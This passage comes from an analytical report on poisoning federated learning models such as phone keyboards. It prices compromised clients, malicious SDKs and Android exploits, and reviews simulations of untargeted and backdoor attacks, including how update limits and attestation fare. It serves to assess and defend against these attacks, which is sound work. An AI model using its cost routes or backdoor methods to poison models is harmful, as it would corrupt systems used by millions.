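The clearest exception is a malicious library inside the app that does the training. Every client that installs the affected version also installs the library, so its maker could reach nearly all of the population within weeks without rooting any phones, whether that population is three million or a billion. Attestation would offer little protection, because it checks that the app is the one its developer released, and the developer would have released it with the library inside.

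Shejwalkar and colleagues mention the compromise of a popular app or SDK only as a way to start a botnet. They say the attacker must then exploit unpatched security holes and keep control of the phone. Neither step is necessary if the SDK is already in the app that does the training, so the cost they describe doesn't apply. The SDK's maker also wouldn't normally control the server.

Hazum and colleagues found 11 apps on Google Play that contained a dormant library from the operator of the Agent Smith malware. The library showed ordinary adverts until the operator's server sent a command to deliver malware. Two of the apps had reached 10 million downloads by the time Google removed them. There is no sign that any of the 11 trained a shared model, but if one of the larger ones had, the operator could have controlled almost all of its clients.

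In some app stores, developers commonly include code that works against their users, such as proxy libraries. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the research company Spur found these libraries in 42 percent of the apps available for LG's smart televisions and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. These are shares of apps, not of televisions in use, and phone app stores may be stricter. But a developer who is paid to include a proxy library might also include a worse library without examining it.

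The risk differs greatly between companies. Google and Apple can examine every library in their own keyboards, and a rogue library would probably have to get past several reviewers. A smaller company that adds federated learning to an app full of advertising and analytics code has much less protection. If it buys the training software from another firm, that firm may also run the server, in which case the insider argument applies again. Otherwise, a malicious library gives an outsider a majority of clients while the server remains honest. No aggregation rule that relies on an honest majority could withstand that, so the company's main defence would be to check the code before releasing the app.

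## What it costs to control a given share of clients

An attacker with no code inside the training app has to get control of phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues base much of their case against high shares on the cost of doing so. They describe three methods: buying phones for about $25 each and rooting them, paying for access to an existing undetected botnet, or building a new botnet by compromising a popular app or SDK.

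The attacker then has to keep the phones usable by hiding from malware scanners and passing attestation. The attacker may also have to pay skilled engineers to keep up with changes to the app and the training jobs. Poisoning a model may also mean giving up the income the attacker could make by using the same engineers and phones for stolen logins, advertising fraud, bank fraud or ransomware.

Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an attacker who can alter an app could make it misbehave directly instead of poisoning a model. However, direct sabotage affects only the people using the altered app. An attacker who sabotages the keyboard on 0.1 percent of phones gives bad suggestions to 0.1 percent of users, but could give them to everyone who uses the shared model if those same phones managed to poison it.

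The only price Shejwalkar and colleagues give in this argument is $25 for a phone, and they give no source for it. They call the cost of a large botnet "non-trivial" but don't calculate the total cost of controlling any given share of clients.

### The price of bought and hijacked phones

Bought phones enlarge the population, just as fake clients do. If the attacker adds k phones to a population of N, the attacker's share is M = k / (N + k). Solving for k gives

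k = M · N / (1 − M)

An attacker who wants to control 25 percent of a population that starts with three million phones must add one million, which makes up a quarter of the new total of four million. For shares of 1 percent or less, dividing by 1 − M, where M is the attacker's share, makes almost no difference to the number needed.

Hijacked phones already belong to the population, so M · N of them are enough. But the attacker may have to pay for many devices that turn out not to run the app. If each device costs p dollars and a fraction u of them run the app, then

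cost = M · N · p / u

Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that 1 percent of devices have the app, so the attacker spends $100 on 100 hijacked devices to get one usable client. The table uses $100 for hijacked phones and $25 for bought ones.

| Compromised share | 1 billion phones, bought | 1 billion phones, hijacked | 3 million phones, bought | 3 million phones, hijacked |
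|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.5 million | $10 million | $7,500 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | $25 million | $100 million | $75,000 | $300,000 |
| 1% | $253 million | $1 billion | $758,000 | $3 million |
| 10% | $2.8 billion | $10 billion | $8.3 million | $30 million |
| 25% | $8.3 billion | $25 billion | $25 million | $75 million |

With a population of a billion clients, these figures support the objection to high shares. To control 25 percent, an attacker would have to find and buy 333 million phones, which would cost $8.3 billion in hardware alone. Under Mozaffari and colleagues' assumptions, hijacking that share would take 25 billion devices, about three for every person on Earth.

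The figures give much less support to the expert ceilings. At $25 a phone, controlling 0.1 percent of a billion clients costs $25 million, and controlling 0.01 percent costs $2.5 million. Many governments and large companies could afford either. The cost also rises roughly in proportion to the share, so it gives no particular reason to set the limit at 0.1 percent. Controlling 10 percent, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider practical, would cost $2.8 billion, a third of the price of 25 percent.

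Controlling a given share of clients costs far less in a small population. The $25 million that buys 0.1 percent of a billion phones would buy 25 percent of three million. Mouri and colleagues say an attack typically requires 20 percent of a million devices, which would cost $6.25 million. Controlling 0.1 percent of Gboard's Portuguese population would cost about $21,000.

Someone also has to set up the phones. At 15 minutes each, 3,000 phones would take one person 750 hours, or four to five months of full-time work. A million phones would take about 125 person-years, and 333 million would take more than 40,000.

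A $25 phone may not meet the training system's memory and Android version requirements. If a suitable phone costs $100, all the figures for bought phones are four times as high, and buying enough phones to control 0.1 percent of three million clients costs $300,000.

Other factors lower the cost. After the attack, the attacker can sell the phones or use them against later training runs. The attacker also needs fewer phones if the server favours those that are always available.

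### Why phones differ from cameras and routers

Mozaffari and colleagues chose their figures for a model that learns from traffic cameras, and they mention Wi-Fi routers as a similar case. They present $1 as a low price for such a device, and the 1 percent is only an illustration.

Cameras and routers are easier to hijack than phones and easier to keep control of. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) describes Mirai, malware that infects such devices. Restarting a device removes Mirai, but the operator can usually infect it again almost immediately, because owners rarely install security updates. A phone usually has a malware scanner and a sandbox around each app. One dollar might pay for getting a harmful app onto a phone, but that price wouldn't include control of the operating system.

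Much more than 1 percent of phones could have a popular app, but the share in any one population could be below 1 percent. If a botnet is spread evenly over a billion installations and the population is three million, 0.3 percent of the botnet's phones are in the population. At $1 a phone, a usable client would then cost $333. If the attacker can choose the country and 10 percent of the phones there are in the population, the cost drops to $10.

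Mozaffari and colleagues also assume that botnet owners generally don't know which apps their devices run, so the buyer has to discard 99 devices out of 100. That isn't always true on Android. In *The Fuyao Enterprise*, Falé describes research by the security company Bitsight on a popular brand of television box. The boxes regularly sent a list of every installed app to an expired web domain, which Bitsight registered. A botnet owner with such lists could sell the buyer only the devices that run the right app and sell the rest to someone else, so a usable client might cost closer to $1 than to $100.

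The same case shows how little access can cost. The expired domain was part of a factory-installed backdoor that gave full control of the boxes, and Falé puts the number of exposed devices at more than 400,000. Anyone else who had registered the domain could have controlled them for the price of the registration. But these were television boxes, and such a backdoor would be much rarer on certified phones.

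An attacker who mixes compromised clients with fake ones wastes far fewer devices. On Mozaffari and colleagues' assumptions, 100 compromised clients cost $10,000 and 100 fake ones cost $100. A mixture of three compromised clients and 97 fakes costs $300, because the attacker must buy 300 devices to find three with the app and can then install it on 97 of the others. In general, an attack with m malicious clients, of which m′ must be compromised clients with real data, requires 100m′ or m devices, whichever is larger. The saving depends on the server accepting the extra devices.

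### What sellers actually charge

Researchers have documented prices for installing software on other people's devices, mostly ordinary computers. *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, by Caballero, Grier and colleagues, studied criminal services that infect computers with a customer's malware for a fee. Caballero reports prices from $7 per thousand computers in Asia to $180 per thousand in the United States and some European countries, or 0.7 to 18 cents per computer.

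Putman and colleagues use 9.35 cents per infection in their calculations. This is the midpoint between $7 and $180 per thousand infections, not the average price that buyers paid. Both prices date from around 2011.

In a less openly criminal version of this trade, companies pay to have their software bundled with programs people want, and users click to accept the whole bundle. Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues tracked four of the largest networks from January 2015 to January 2016 in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*. Developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation. Websites advertising rates for 219 regions listed prices from $0.01 to $2.09. These networks also targeted Windows computers.

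For Android, the best source is Kaspersky's *Overview of Google Play threats sold on the dark web*, which covers offers on nine criminal forums between 2019 and 2023. Sellers charged $0.10 to $1, or $0.50 on average, to get a user to install an app through advertising. In one offer, users in the United States and Australia were the most expensive, at $0.80. A tool for getting harmful code into an app on Google Play cost $2,000 to $20,000, or $6,975 on average.

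At $0.50 per installation, a usable client costs $5 if 10 percent of the phones belong to the right population. An attacker could then reach 0.1 percent of three million phones for $15,000 plus about $7,000 for the tool, which is less than a third of the price of buying phones. But the attacker would get only a sandboxed app, which might allow data poisoning if the user grants it extra permissions, but not model poisoning. Some users will refuse the permissions or delete the app, so the real price per client would be higher.

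#### Exploits

An attacker needs root-level access to poison a model from other people's phones, and getting it usually requires an exploit, a working method of using a software flaw. The most expensive exploits take over a phone without the owner tapping anything. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers $5 million for one that works on Android, according to Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*. SecurityWeek reports that a Russian broker, Operation Zero, raised its top offer for Android and iPhone exploits to $20 million.

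Those are offers, which don't prove that anyone sold at that price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability and treats brokers' price lists and forum listings as unconfirmed, including Operation Zero's $20 million offer. In 2022, Google did pay a reward of $605,000, its record according to ForkLog, for an exploit that combined five Android flaws. But as *What Is a Bug Worth?* explains, reward programs and brokers pay for different things. A broker's customers want exclusive use of a working exploit, while Google wants to fix the flaws.

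The most expensive exploits, which work without a tap, are valuable because they can reach one particular person. A poisoner doesn't need them, because any phone in the right population will do. An attacker who has already got an app onto many phones needs only an exploit that turns the app's limited access into root access. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0day exploit LPE for Android* (2026) records a seller asking $50,000 for one in June 2026. Brokers have usually priced such exploits at $100,000 to $500,000.

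An exploit costs the same however many phones the attacker uses it on, so the cost per phone falls as the attack grows. A $50,000 exploit costs $167 per phone if it is used on 300 phones and five cents per phone if it is used on a million. If each usable client costs a further $5 with hijacked phones, compared with $25 with bought ones, hijacking becomes cheaper than buying above 2,500 usable clients for a $50,000 exploit and above 250,000 for a $5 million exploit. An attacker who wants only a few hundred phones in a small population would therefore do better to buy them.

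Heavy use also shortens the time an exploit keeps working. An attack on a million phones would give Google many chances to notice it and fix the flaw. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, includes the risk of exposure and the loss of value over time among the costs that determine an exploit's worth.

#### A place inside other apps

Residential proxy companies pay app developers to include their SDKs. Decodo offers up to $0.20 per active user per month. Proxyway reports published rates of $0.001 to $0.03 per user per day, or about $0.03 to $0.90 per month.

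These rates suggest what an attacker might pay to put code inside the app that trains the model. An app with three million active users could earn up to $600,000 a month from Decodo, while buying enough phones to make up half of a three-million population would cost $75 million. A harmful library would probably cost more than a legal one, unless the attacker deceived the developer about what it did. Still, if a company does not check the libraries in its app, paying to have one included is by far the cheapest way for an attacker to reach most of its clients.

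The table lists the documented prices together. None of them is for a phone that an attacker could use for model poisoning straight away.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on one computer | $0.007–0.18 | black-market fee | Caballero |
| Unwanted software on one Windows computer | $0.10–1.50 | commercial rate | Thomas and colleagues |
| An app on one Android phone, through advertising | $0.10–1 | forum offers | Kaspersky |
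| A place in another developer's app | up to $0.20 per user per month | published rate | Decodo |
| A tool for getting harmful code into Google Play | $2,000–20,000 | forum offers | Kaspersky |
| Root access from an app already on the phone | $50,000 | one asking price | Positive Technologies |
| An exploit combining five Android flaws | $605,000 | reward that Google paid | ForkLog |
| Control of an Android phone without a tap | $5 million | broker's offer | Trend Micro |

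### Attestation and engineers

Attestation's clearest effect is to raise the price of fake clients. *MPAF* (2022), which introduced an attack based on fake clients, argues that they are cheap because free software can simulate many rooted Android phones on one computer. If attestation works, the server rejects all the simulated phones. Each malicious client then needs a real phone, which raises its minimum price from a small fraction of a computer's price to about $25.

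The prices for bought phones apply most directly to data poisoning, because attestation adds nothing to the cost of that attack. An attacker who roots the phones has to hide the change, and the markets described above have no listed price for doing that on thousands of phones at once. If one technique worked on every phone, the cost per phone could be small. If Google caught and excluded half the phones during training, the attacker would need to buy twice as many.

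An attacker can imitate a phone much more easily when nobody checks the hardware. The television boxes that Falé studied presented themselves as Samsung, Xiaomi and Huawei phones to earn more from advertisers, using profiles sent by the operators' servers. This worked on advertising networks because they had to rely largely on what each device reported about itself.

Model poisoning also requires engineering work, most of which a data poisoner avoids. Putman and colleagues cite an estimate by the security researcher Charlie Miller that a junior malware developer earns about $125,000 a year. Four such developers working for six months would cost $250,000, more than three times the price of the phones needed to control 0.1 percent of three million clients. The phones for 0.01 percent cost $7,500, so the developers would cost 33 times as much.

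Labour costs therefore help explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues set a lower ceiling for model poisoning, but only for small populations. In a population of a billion, a data poisoner would spend $25 million on phones to reach 0.1 percent, and the $250,000 in labour is only 1 percent of that. An attacker with the same $25 million could control almost the same share for model poisoning, as long as the rooted phones passed attestation. For bought phones at that scale, the tenfold gap between the two ceilings depends almost entirely on attestation.

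Ready-made tools and a division of labour can also reduce the number of specialists an attacker needs. ThaiCERT's *New Android Malware “Cellik” Found Hidden in Google Play Apps* (2025) reports that criminals can rent Cellik, which inserts harmful code into legitimate apps, from about $150 a month. An altered training app would still have to pass attestation. The group behind the television boxes built its fraud tasks in a visual editor based on one that teaches children to program. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes one of its developers as saying that only a few highly skilled people were needed. But clicking on adverts is simpler and more repetitive than keeping up with changes to another company's training software.

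### What else the phones could earn

Hijacked devices have other uses, and estimates of the income from those uses vary greatly. The table shows each estimate as monthly income per device.

| Use | Devices | Income per device per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling internet connections (Kimwolf) | 2 million | about $0.04 | HackingPassion |
| Attacks that overload websites | 30,000 | $0.87 | Putman and colleagues |
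| Spam | 10,000 | $30 | Putman and colleagues |
| Advertising fraud on television boxes | 38,000 | $30–38 | Falé |
| Click fraud on computers | 140,000 | up to $179 | Putman and colleagues |
| Bank fraud | 30,000 | $627 | Putman and colleagues |

The highest figures are poor guides to the income from an ordinary phone. The bank fraud estimate comes from one campaign that stole $47 million in two and a half months, and a thief can empty an account only once. The click fraud estimate is based on advertisers' losses rather than the operators' financial records. Falé assumed ten clicks per box per day at ten cents each, plus up to 25 cents for displaying adverts, and acknowledged that advertising networks would reject some of the traffic.

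Phones may earn far less. CopyCat made its operators only about 11 cents per infected phone. A million devices would earn $44,000 a month at HackingPassion's rate for Kimwolf and at least $30 million at Falé's rate. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the lost income would hardly deter an attacker willing to spend millions.

An operator can use a phone to poison a model and still use it for other purposes, such as fraud, when it isn't training. Botnet operators already combine several businesses. KrebsOnSecurity explains that the operators of the boxes in Falé's study sold the boxes' internet connections while the television was on and used the boxes for advertising fraud while it was off. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* describes Kimwolf's operators selling bandwidth, installing apps for payment and renting out the botnet for attacks on websites.

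The opportunity cost is then the engineers' time plus the added risk of losing the botnet. Suppose a million phones each earn ten cents a month and would otherwise last ten more months. They are worth $1 million to the operator, so a 10 percent greater chance of losing them costs $100,000. If each phone earns $30 a month, the same risk costs $30 million. An operator with very profitable phones would be foolish to risk them to attack a keyboard model, but one with a large botnet that earns little per phone might accept a modest fee.

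Synthient's researchers saw signs of that kind of business in Kimwolf, whose operators offered other companies bandwidth for cash up front and sold unlimited use for $1,400 a month. Bandwidth gives a customer no control over the devices, so $1,400 isn't the price of a poisoning attack, but the offers do show that some operators were keen to sell what they had.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

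Opportunity cost is a good reason to expect criminals to use the devices they control for fraud rather than to make a keyboard's suggestions worse, which brings in no money by itself. This reasoning is much weaker for an attacker who values the damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe such an attacker when they explain why untargeted attacks matter. They suggest that a company could gain an advantage by slightly reducing the accuracy of a competitor's model, for example from 85 percent to between 78 and 82 percent. The competitor may never find out that the model could have done better. This attacker would compare the cost of the phones with the value of the customers it might win, not with the income from ransomware. The researchers don't consider that motive in their cost argument later in the same paper.

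The competitor would also risk discovery and prosecution, since employees would know about the plan and large purchases of phones would leave records. These risks might well outweigh the price of the hardware, but they don't depend much on the share of clients controlled. They make an attack less likely, but give an attacker who goes ahead little reason to stop at 0.1 percent.

A state has less to fear from the courts and can spend more. Putman and colleagues report Miller's estimate that a force able to disrupt large parts of US digital infrastructure would cost about $45.5 million. At $25 each, that sum would buy 1.82 million phones. They would make up 0.18 percent of clients if added to a population of one billion, slightly above the ceiling for data poisoning, or 38 percent if added to a population of three million.

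A state that used a $5 million exploit on hundreds of thousands of phones would risk losing it for work that an intelligence agency values more than corrupting a keyboard model, such as reading a foreign minister's messages. *What Is a Bug Worth?* cites a US indictment that puts the price of a single compromised email account, for Chinese government customers, at $10,000 to $75,000. A state could avoid risking the exploit by buying phones instead. For the same $5 million it could buy 200,000, which would make up 6.3 percent of the clients if added to a population of three million.

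At the low end, one determined person could afford the $7,500 needed to buy 300 phones, or 0.01 percent of three million clients. Someone who only wanted to poison the data would not need an exploit, engineers or a way around attestation. Whether such a small share could achieve anything is a separate question.

### Whether AI is changing the price

AI could make attacks cheaper by finding flaws and working out how an app's training code operates. It could also help companies find and fix the same flaws first. Ellis argued in April 2026 that AI is reducing the time both attackers and defenders need. Google's threat intelligence team also expected AI to speed up the race between the two in 2026, according to Breached.company's *Google Tracks 90 Zero-Days Exploited in 2025*. Neither measures the effect on prices.

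Specialists can already find flaws quickly. Project Zero (2026), Google's team for finding software flaws, described an exploit for Pixel phones that combined two flaws. One researcher found the first in less than two days, and another the second in less than a day. Those times don't include turning the flaws into a working exploit, and they don't show how much AI would have helped.

Published prices are also inconclusive. The $50,000 asking price from June 2026 is at most half the usual minimum for that kind of exploit, which is consistent with AI having made flaws easier to find. But it is a single listing, and the exploit may have been unreliable or the seller dishonest. Offers for the most powerful exploits have risen. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) reported a top offer of $2.5 million for Android, half of what Crowdfense offers now. Better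 security, greater demand or both could explain the increase. Crowdfense set its price in 2024, so that price can't reflect any effect AI has had since.

Faster fixes help only once owners install them, and many of CopyCat's victims had not. A company running federated learning can refuse to train on phones without recent updates. Under that rule, if AI speeds up patching, an attacker would have to replace exploits more often, which would raise the cost of keeping hijacked phones in the population.

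AI can also increase what operators earn from other uses of hijacked devices. The television boxes in Falé's study used an image-recognition model to find adverts on a page, which made the fraud less likely to fail when a website changed its layout. An operator who earns more from fraud has more to lose by risking the botnet on a poisoning attack.

Engineering labour is probably the cost that AI can reduce most. If AI cut the $250,000 for engineers by 90 percent, a model-poisoning attack with 300 bought phones would cost about $32,500 instead of $257,500, leaving aside attestation. With a million bought phones, the total would fall by less than 1 percent, from $25.25 million to about $25.03 million, because AI doesn't make the phones cheaper.

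## Simulations at low and high shares

Buying 300 phones, enough for 0.01 percent of a population of three million, costs about $7,500. Whether that is worth the money to an attacker depends on what such a small share can do to a model. In simulations of untargeted attacks, the damage depends mostly on whether the server limits the size of updates. Without a limit, one compromised client can ruin the model in one round, but with a limit, even 1 percent of clients do little damage, and large losses appear only at 10 or 20 percent. Backdoors are harder to rule out at low shares, because researchers have planted them with 2 percent of clients.

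### Testing the low ceilings

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated attacks at shares of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. They trained one model to recognise handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset), one to sort small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR10), and one to sort shopping records into 100 classes (Purchase). Companies don't publish the data that phones train on, so the researchers divided these public datasets among simulated clients and made each client's data different. FEMNIST comes from only 3,400 writers, so they split each writer's images into ten parts to get 34,000 clients.

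| | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients in the population (N) | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients per round (n) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average examples per client | about 20 | 50 | about 37 |
| Compromised clients at 0.01% | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Compromised clients at 0.1% | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Compromised clients at 1% | 340 | 10 | 50 |
| Compromised clients at 10% | 3,400 | 100 | 500 |

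In the data poisoning attack, the attacker pooled the data from all the compromised clients, added noisy copies, and gave every example a wrong label. In the main tests, each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 of these examples, hundreds of times as many as an honest client had. More bad data makes an update longer and more harmful. In the model poisoning attack, the attacker trained the model in reverse, so that its errors grew. When the server used plain averaging, the attacker then multiplied the update by a huge number, such as 10²⁰.

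In their introduction, the researchers give the following accuracies for plain averaging at their two ceilings.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

For 1 and 10 percent, they plot the results for plain averaging but don't state the numbers. They explain that in the model poisoning attack at those shares, the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised client.

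Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from the results at the ceilings that plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. They say this contradicts earlier claims that a single compromised client can stop a model from converging. The contradiction is smaller than it sounds, because the simulated attack does what Blanchard and colleagues proved one client can do, which is dictate the average of a round it takes part in. The model survives for as long as it does because the server usually selects no compromised client.

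### Two results for the same attack

The accuracy losses in the paper's introduction don't match those in its results section. For FEMNIST, model poisoning at 0.01 percent lowers accuracy by 10 points in the introduction but by about 2 in the results section. Data poisoning at 0.1 percent lowers it by 2 points in the introduction and by about 5 in the results section.

The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE symposium still has both sets of figures. Shejwalkar's doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), repeats the losses of about 2 and 5 points without mentioning the others. The accuracy without an attack also varies. For FEMNIST it is 83.4, 82.3 or 82.4 percent, depending on the section, and for Purchase it is 85.4 or 81.2 percent. The gap for Purchase is larger than several of the losses the researchers attribute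 to attacks.

The difference matters because the researchers consider a loss of 3 to 7 points significant for a real service, and 10 points is well above that range while 2 points is just below it. If the introduction is right, an attacker at the lowest expert ceiling could seriously damage an unprotected model.

Luck could explain the two figures for model poisoning, since two runs of the same experiment could easily produce losses of 2 and 10 points. When 0.01 percent of clients are compromised, a FEMNIST round of 50 clients has a 0.5 percent chance of including one. The first such round comes after about 200 rounds on average, but it has a 22 percent chance of coming within the first 50, when the model has learned little, and an 8 percent chance of not coming at all in 500.

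That wouldn't explain the data poisoning figures, which may come from tests with different amounts of mislabelled data. But the paper is inconsistent even about the same amount. The loss of about 5 points comes from clients with 20,000 mislabelled images each, about 1,000 times the average, yet in a later section the researchers call the effect of that amount negligible for any share up to 1 percent.

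### A tenth of a client

The researchers report a CIFAR10 result for 0.01 percent of 1,000 clients, or a tenth of a client, but don't explain how they simulated it.

They may have given each selected client a 0.01 percent chance of being compromised, as if the server were drawing from a much larger population. The 1,000 rounds of 25 clients would then include an average of 2.5 compromised selections, with the first after about 400 rounds on average. Alternatively, they may have rounded up to one compromised client, which the server would select about once every 40 rounds. The true share would then be 0.1 percent, ten times the stated share.

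The reported accuracy of 82.9 percent fits the first method better, because a model ruined around round 40 of 1,000 would probably have scored much lower. But under the first method, the result depends on two or three chance events per run. The Purchase test depends even more on chance, with an average of 1.25 compromised selections in the whole run and a 29 percent chance of none.

Of the three datasets, only FEMNIST has enough clients for 0.01 percent to be at least one client, and even there it is only three or four. The results at 0.1 percent are more reliable, although in CIFAR10 that share is a single client.

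### Small cohorts protect plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the way the server selects clients. It takes such a small fraction of the population that many rounds contain no compromised client. However, what matters is the number of clients selected, not the fraction. When the population is much larger than the cohort, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is

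P = 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

where M is the compromised share and n is the size of the cohort. The population size N doesn't appear in the formula.

| Compromised share | n = 25 | n = 50 | n = 5,000 | n = 6,500 (Gboard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 39% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 93% | 99.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

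The simulations used cohorts of 25 and 50, although Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real systems select up to 5,000 clients per round. With a cohort of 5,000, an attacker at their lowest ceiling would get a compromised client into the training after 2.5 rounds on average instead of 200, so a plain average with no limit on updates would be useless almost from the start.

The researchers saw signs of this in their own tests. With 1 percent of clients compromised, changing the cohort size made no noticeable difference to most attacks, but model poisoning against plain averaging did more damage as the cohort grew. Their broad conclusion that production systems are safe with plain averaging therefore doesn't hold for model poisoning in a system with large cohorts. It may hold for a system that selects a few dozen clients per round and trains for only a few hundred rounds.

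An update 10²⁰ times too large is also easy to detect. Even if the server received only the sum of the updates, that sum would be absurdly large, and the server could discard the round. A careful attacker would send a less extreme update, and the simulations of plain averaging don't show how much damage that would do at a share of 0.01 percent.

### Scoring a model by its best round

The researchers measure damage by comparing the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. Suppose a model reaches 82 percent by round 300, and a compromised client then reduces it to random guessing for the remaining 200 rounds. Its score is still 82 percent, so if it would have reached 83 percent without the attack, the recorded damage is one percentage point.

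A good argument for this measure is that a company can keep copies of the model from earlier rounds and release the best one, so a late collapse needn't reach any users. The company has to notice the collapse, which is easy when accuracy falls to almost nothing.

Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a company often has no reliable benchmark. Without one, the company will find a small loss much harder to notice and can't be sure of picking the best round. The measure therefore suits attacks that destroy the model, but it makes the defender look too strong when the attack is subtle.

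Restoring an earlier copy also leaves the compromised clients in the population. If the server checks the model after every round and repeats any round that ruins it, each clean round takes an average of 1 / (1 − M)ⁿ attempts, where M is the share of clients compromised and n is the cohort size. With a cohort of 5,000 and 0.01 percent of clients compromised, that is about 1.65 attempts, so training takes roughly 65 percent longer. At 0.1 percent, it is about 149 attempts, which makes training impractical. A company relying on this method alone could therefore train a model at the lower of the two expert ceilings but not at the higher one, which is ten times as large.

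Average accuracy can also hide which classes or users an attack harms most. Khan and colleagues attacked a CIFAR10 model after removing 90 percent of the training images from nine of the ten classes. Overall accuracy fell from 68 to 48 percent. When they counted every class equally, accuracy fell from 52 to 27 percent, because the attack hurt the rare classes more. A keyboard model could likewise keep a good average while becoming much worse for people who write unusually.

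### When the server limits or filters updates

The results differ when the server limits the length of each update or filters out unusual ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested a simple length limit, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, each against an attack adapted to it. The attacker trains the model to increase its error, scales the resulting update to the typical length of an honest one, and then searches for the multiple of it that does the most harm without the rule rejecting it.

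At the two expert ceilings, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets. The same was true in nearly every test at 1 percent, which is 100 times the ceiling for model poisoning. The length limit protected the models about as well as the two rules that need more computation.

These results should carry over to large cohorts much better than those for plain averaging. With a limit in place, a compromised client's share of the average caps the harm it can do, and the compromised clients' expected combined share doesn't depend on cohort size. For model poisoning, this holds only if the server itself enforces the limit.

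Damage can build up over a long training run. The researchers ran model poisoning attacks at 0.1 percent for 5,000 rounds, five to ten times as long as their other tests. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected. Accuracy with the length limit fell by up to 5 points, which could be enough to matter by the researchers' own standard. A run of that length is plausible, since one of Google's early keyboard models trained for 3,000 rounds.

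At 10 percent, the limit no longer gave full protection, and data poisoning became effective against it. On FEMNIST, the trimmed mean did worse than the limit, even though the trimmed mean has a stronger theoretical guarantee.

Khan and colleagues found much larger accuracy losses with the trimmed mean when the attacker controlled 20 percent of clients. Accuracy fell from 82 to 66 percent on FEMNIST and by as much as 50 points on CIFAR10. Their attacker also had the advantage of usually seeing the honest clients' updates, which accounts for some of the difference from the results at 1 percent.

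The other settings of an experiment can matter as much as the share. In tests on pictures of clothing, also at 20 percent, Khan and colleagues varied the attack and how much the clients' data differed. Accuracy was between 84 and 89 percent without an attack. Under attack, it ranged from 84 percent, when clients had similar data and the attack was weaker, to 51 percent, when their data differed greatly and the attack was stronger. Honest updates are more spread out when clients' data differs, so a harmful update stands out less.

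For untargeted attacks on a system with an enforced limit, then, it makes little difference whether the attacker's true share of clients is 0.01 percent or 1 percent, but a share of 20 percent has a much larger effect. The 1 to 10 percent range that Chen and colleagues recommend falls where the outcome changes.

### A language model with 342,477 clients

Image datasets are a poor stand-in for phone keyboard data. Khan and colleagues ran a more realistic test by training a small language model on text from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Each of its 342,477 users was a client, so 0.01 percent would be about 34 clients. The server used cohorts of 50 clients and plain averaging.

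The attack did significant damage when 20 percent of clients were compromised, and less as that share fell. Khan and colleagues report two thresholds below which the model was unaffected, 5 percent in one sentence and 2 percent in another. In this population, those are about 17,100 and 6,850 clients.

They contrast this with the earlier simulations, in which attacks on plain averaging did some damage even at 0.01 percent, and recommend using datasets made for federated learning. But the choice of dataset is probably not the main reason for the difference. Chance in selecting clients is not the main reason either, because if 2 percent of clients were compromised, 64 percent of rounds with a cohort of 50 would include at least one of them.

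A more likely reason is that Khan and colleagues used a weaker attack, Stat-Opt, which pushes against the average direction of the honest updates. Its inventors designed it to get past defences, so it normally keeps the push small enough to avoid rejection. Shejwalkar and colleagues multiplied the harmful update by an arbitrarily large number, because plain averaging never rejects an update.

The server's use of Adam may also have helped, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the updates. A single huge update would therefore move the model only a little, but it would also make the next steps tiny and could stall the training. The Stack Overflow test is good evidence that a restrained attacker with less than 2 percent of clients achieves nothing. It doesn't show that plain averaging is safe from an attacker who sends the most harmful update possible.

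### Backdoors work at lower shares

All the results so far concern untargeted attacks, which have to make the model worse at things that honest clients are constantly training it to do. A backdoor attack changes how the model handles inputs that honest clients rarely have, so fewer honest updates counteract it. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge this difference, noting that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences but has no effect as an untargeted attack on an undefended system. They also cite an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single compromised client made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen input every time.

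Shejwalkar tested backdoors on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients over 1,000 rounds. A semantic backdoor responds to a natural feature of the image, such as a striped background behind a car. An edge-case backdoor uses unusual examples of a familiar object. Here, the attacker taught the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The table shows how often the backdoor worked with plain averaging and with a defence called federated rank learning, in which clients rank the model's connections by importance instead of sending numerical updates.

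| Backdoor | Compromised share | Success with plain averaging | Success with rank learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 2% | 82.7% | 49.2% |
| Semantic | 10% | 95.7% | 91.2% |
| Edge-case | 2% | 77.3% | 64.6% |
| Edge-case | 10% | 94.0% | 90.3% |

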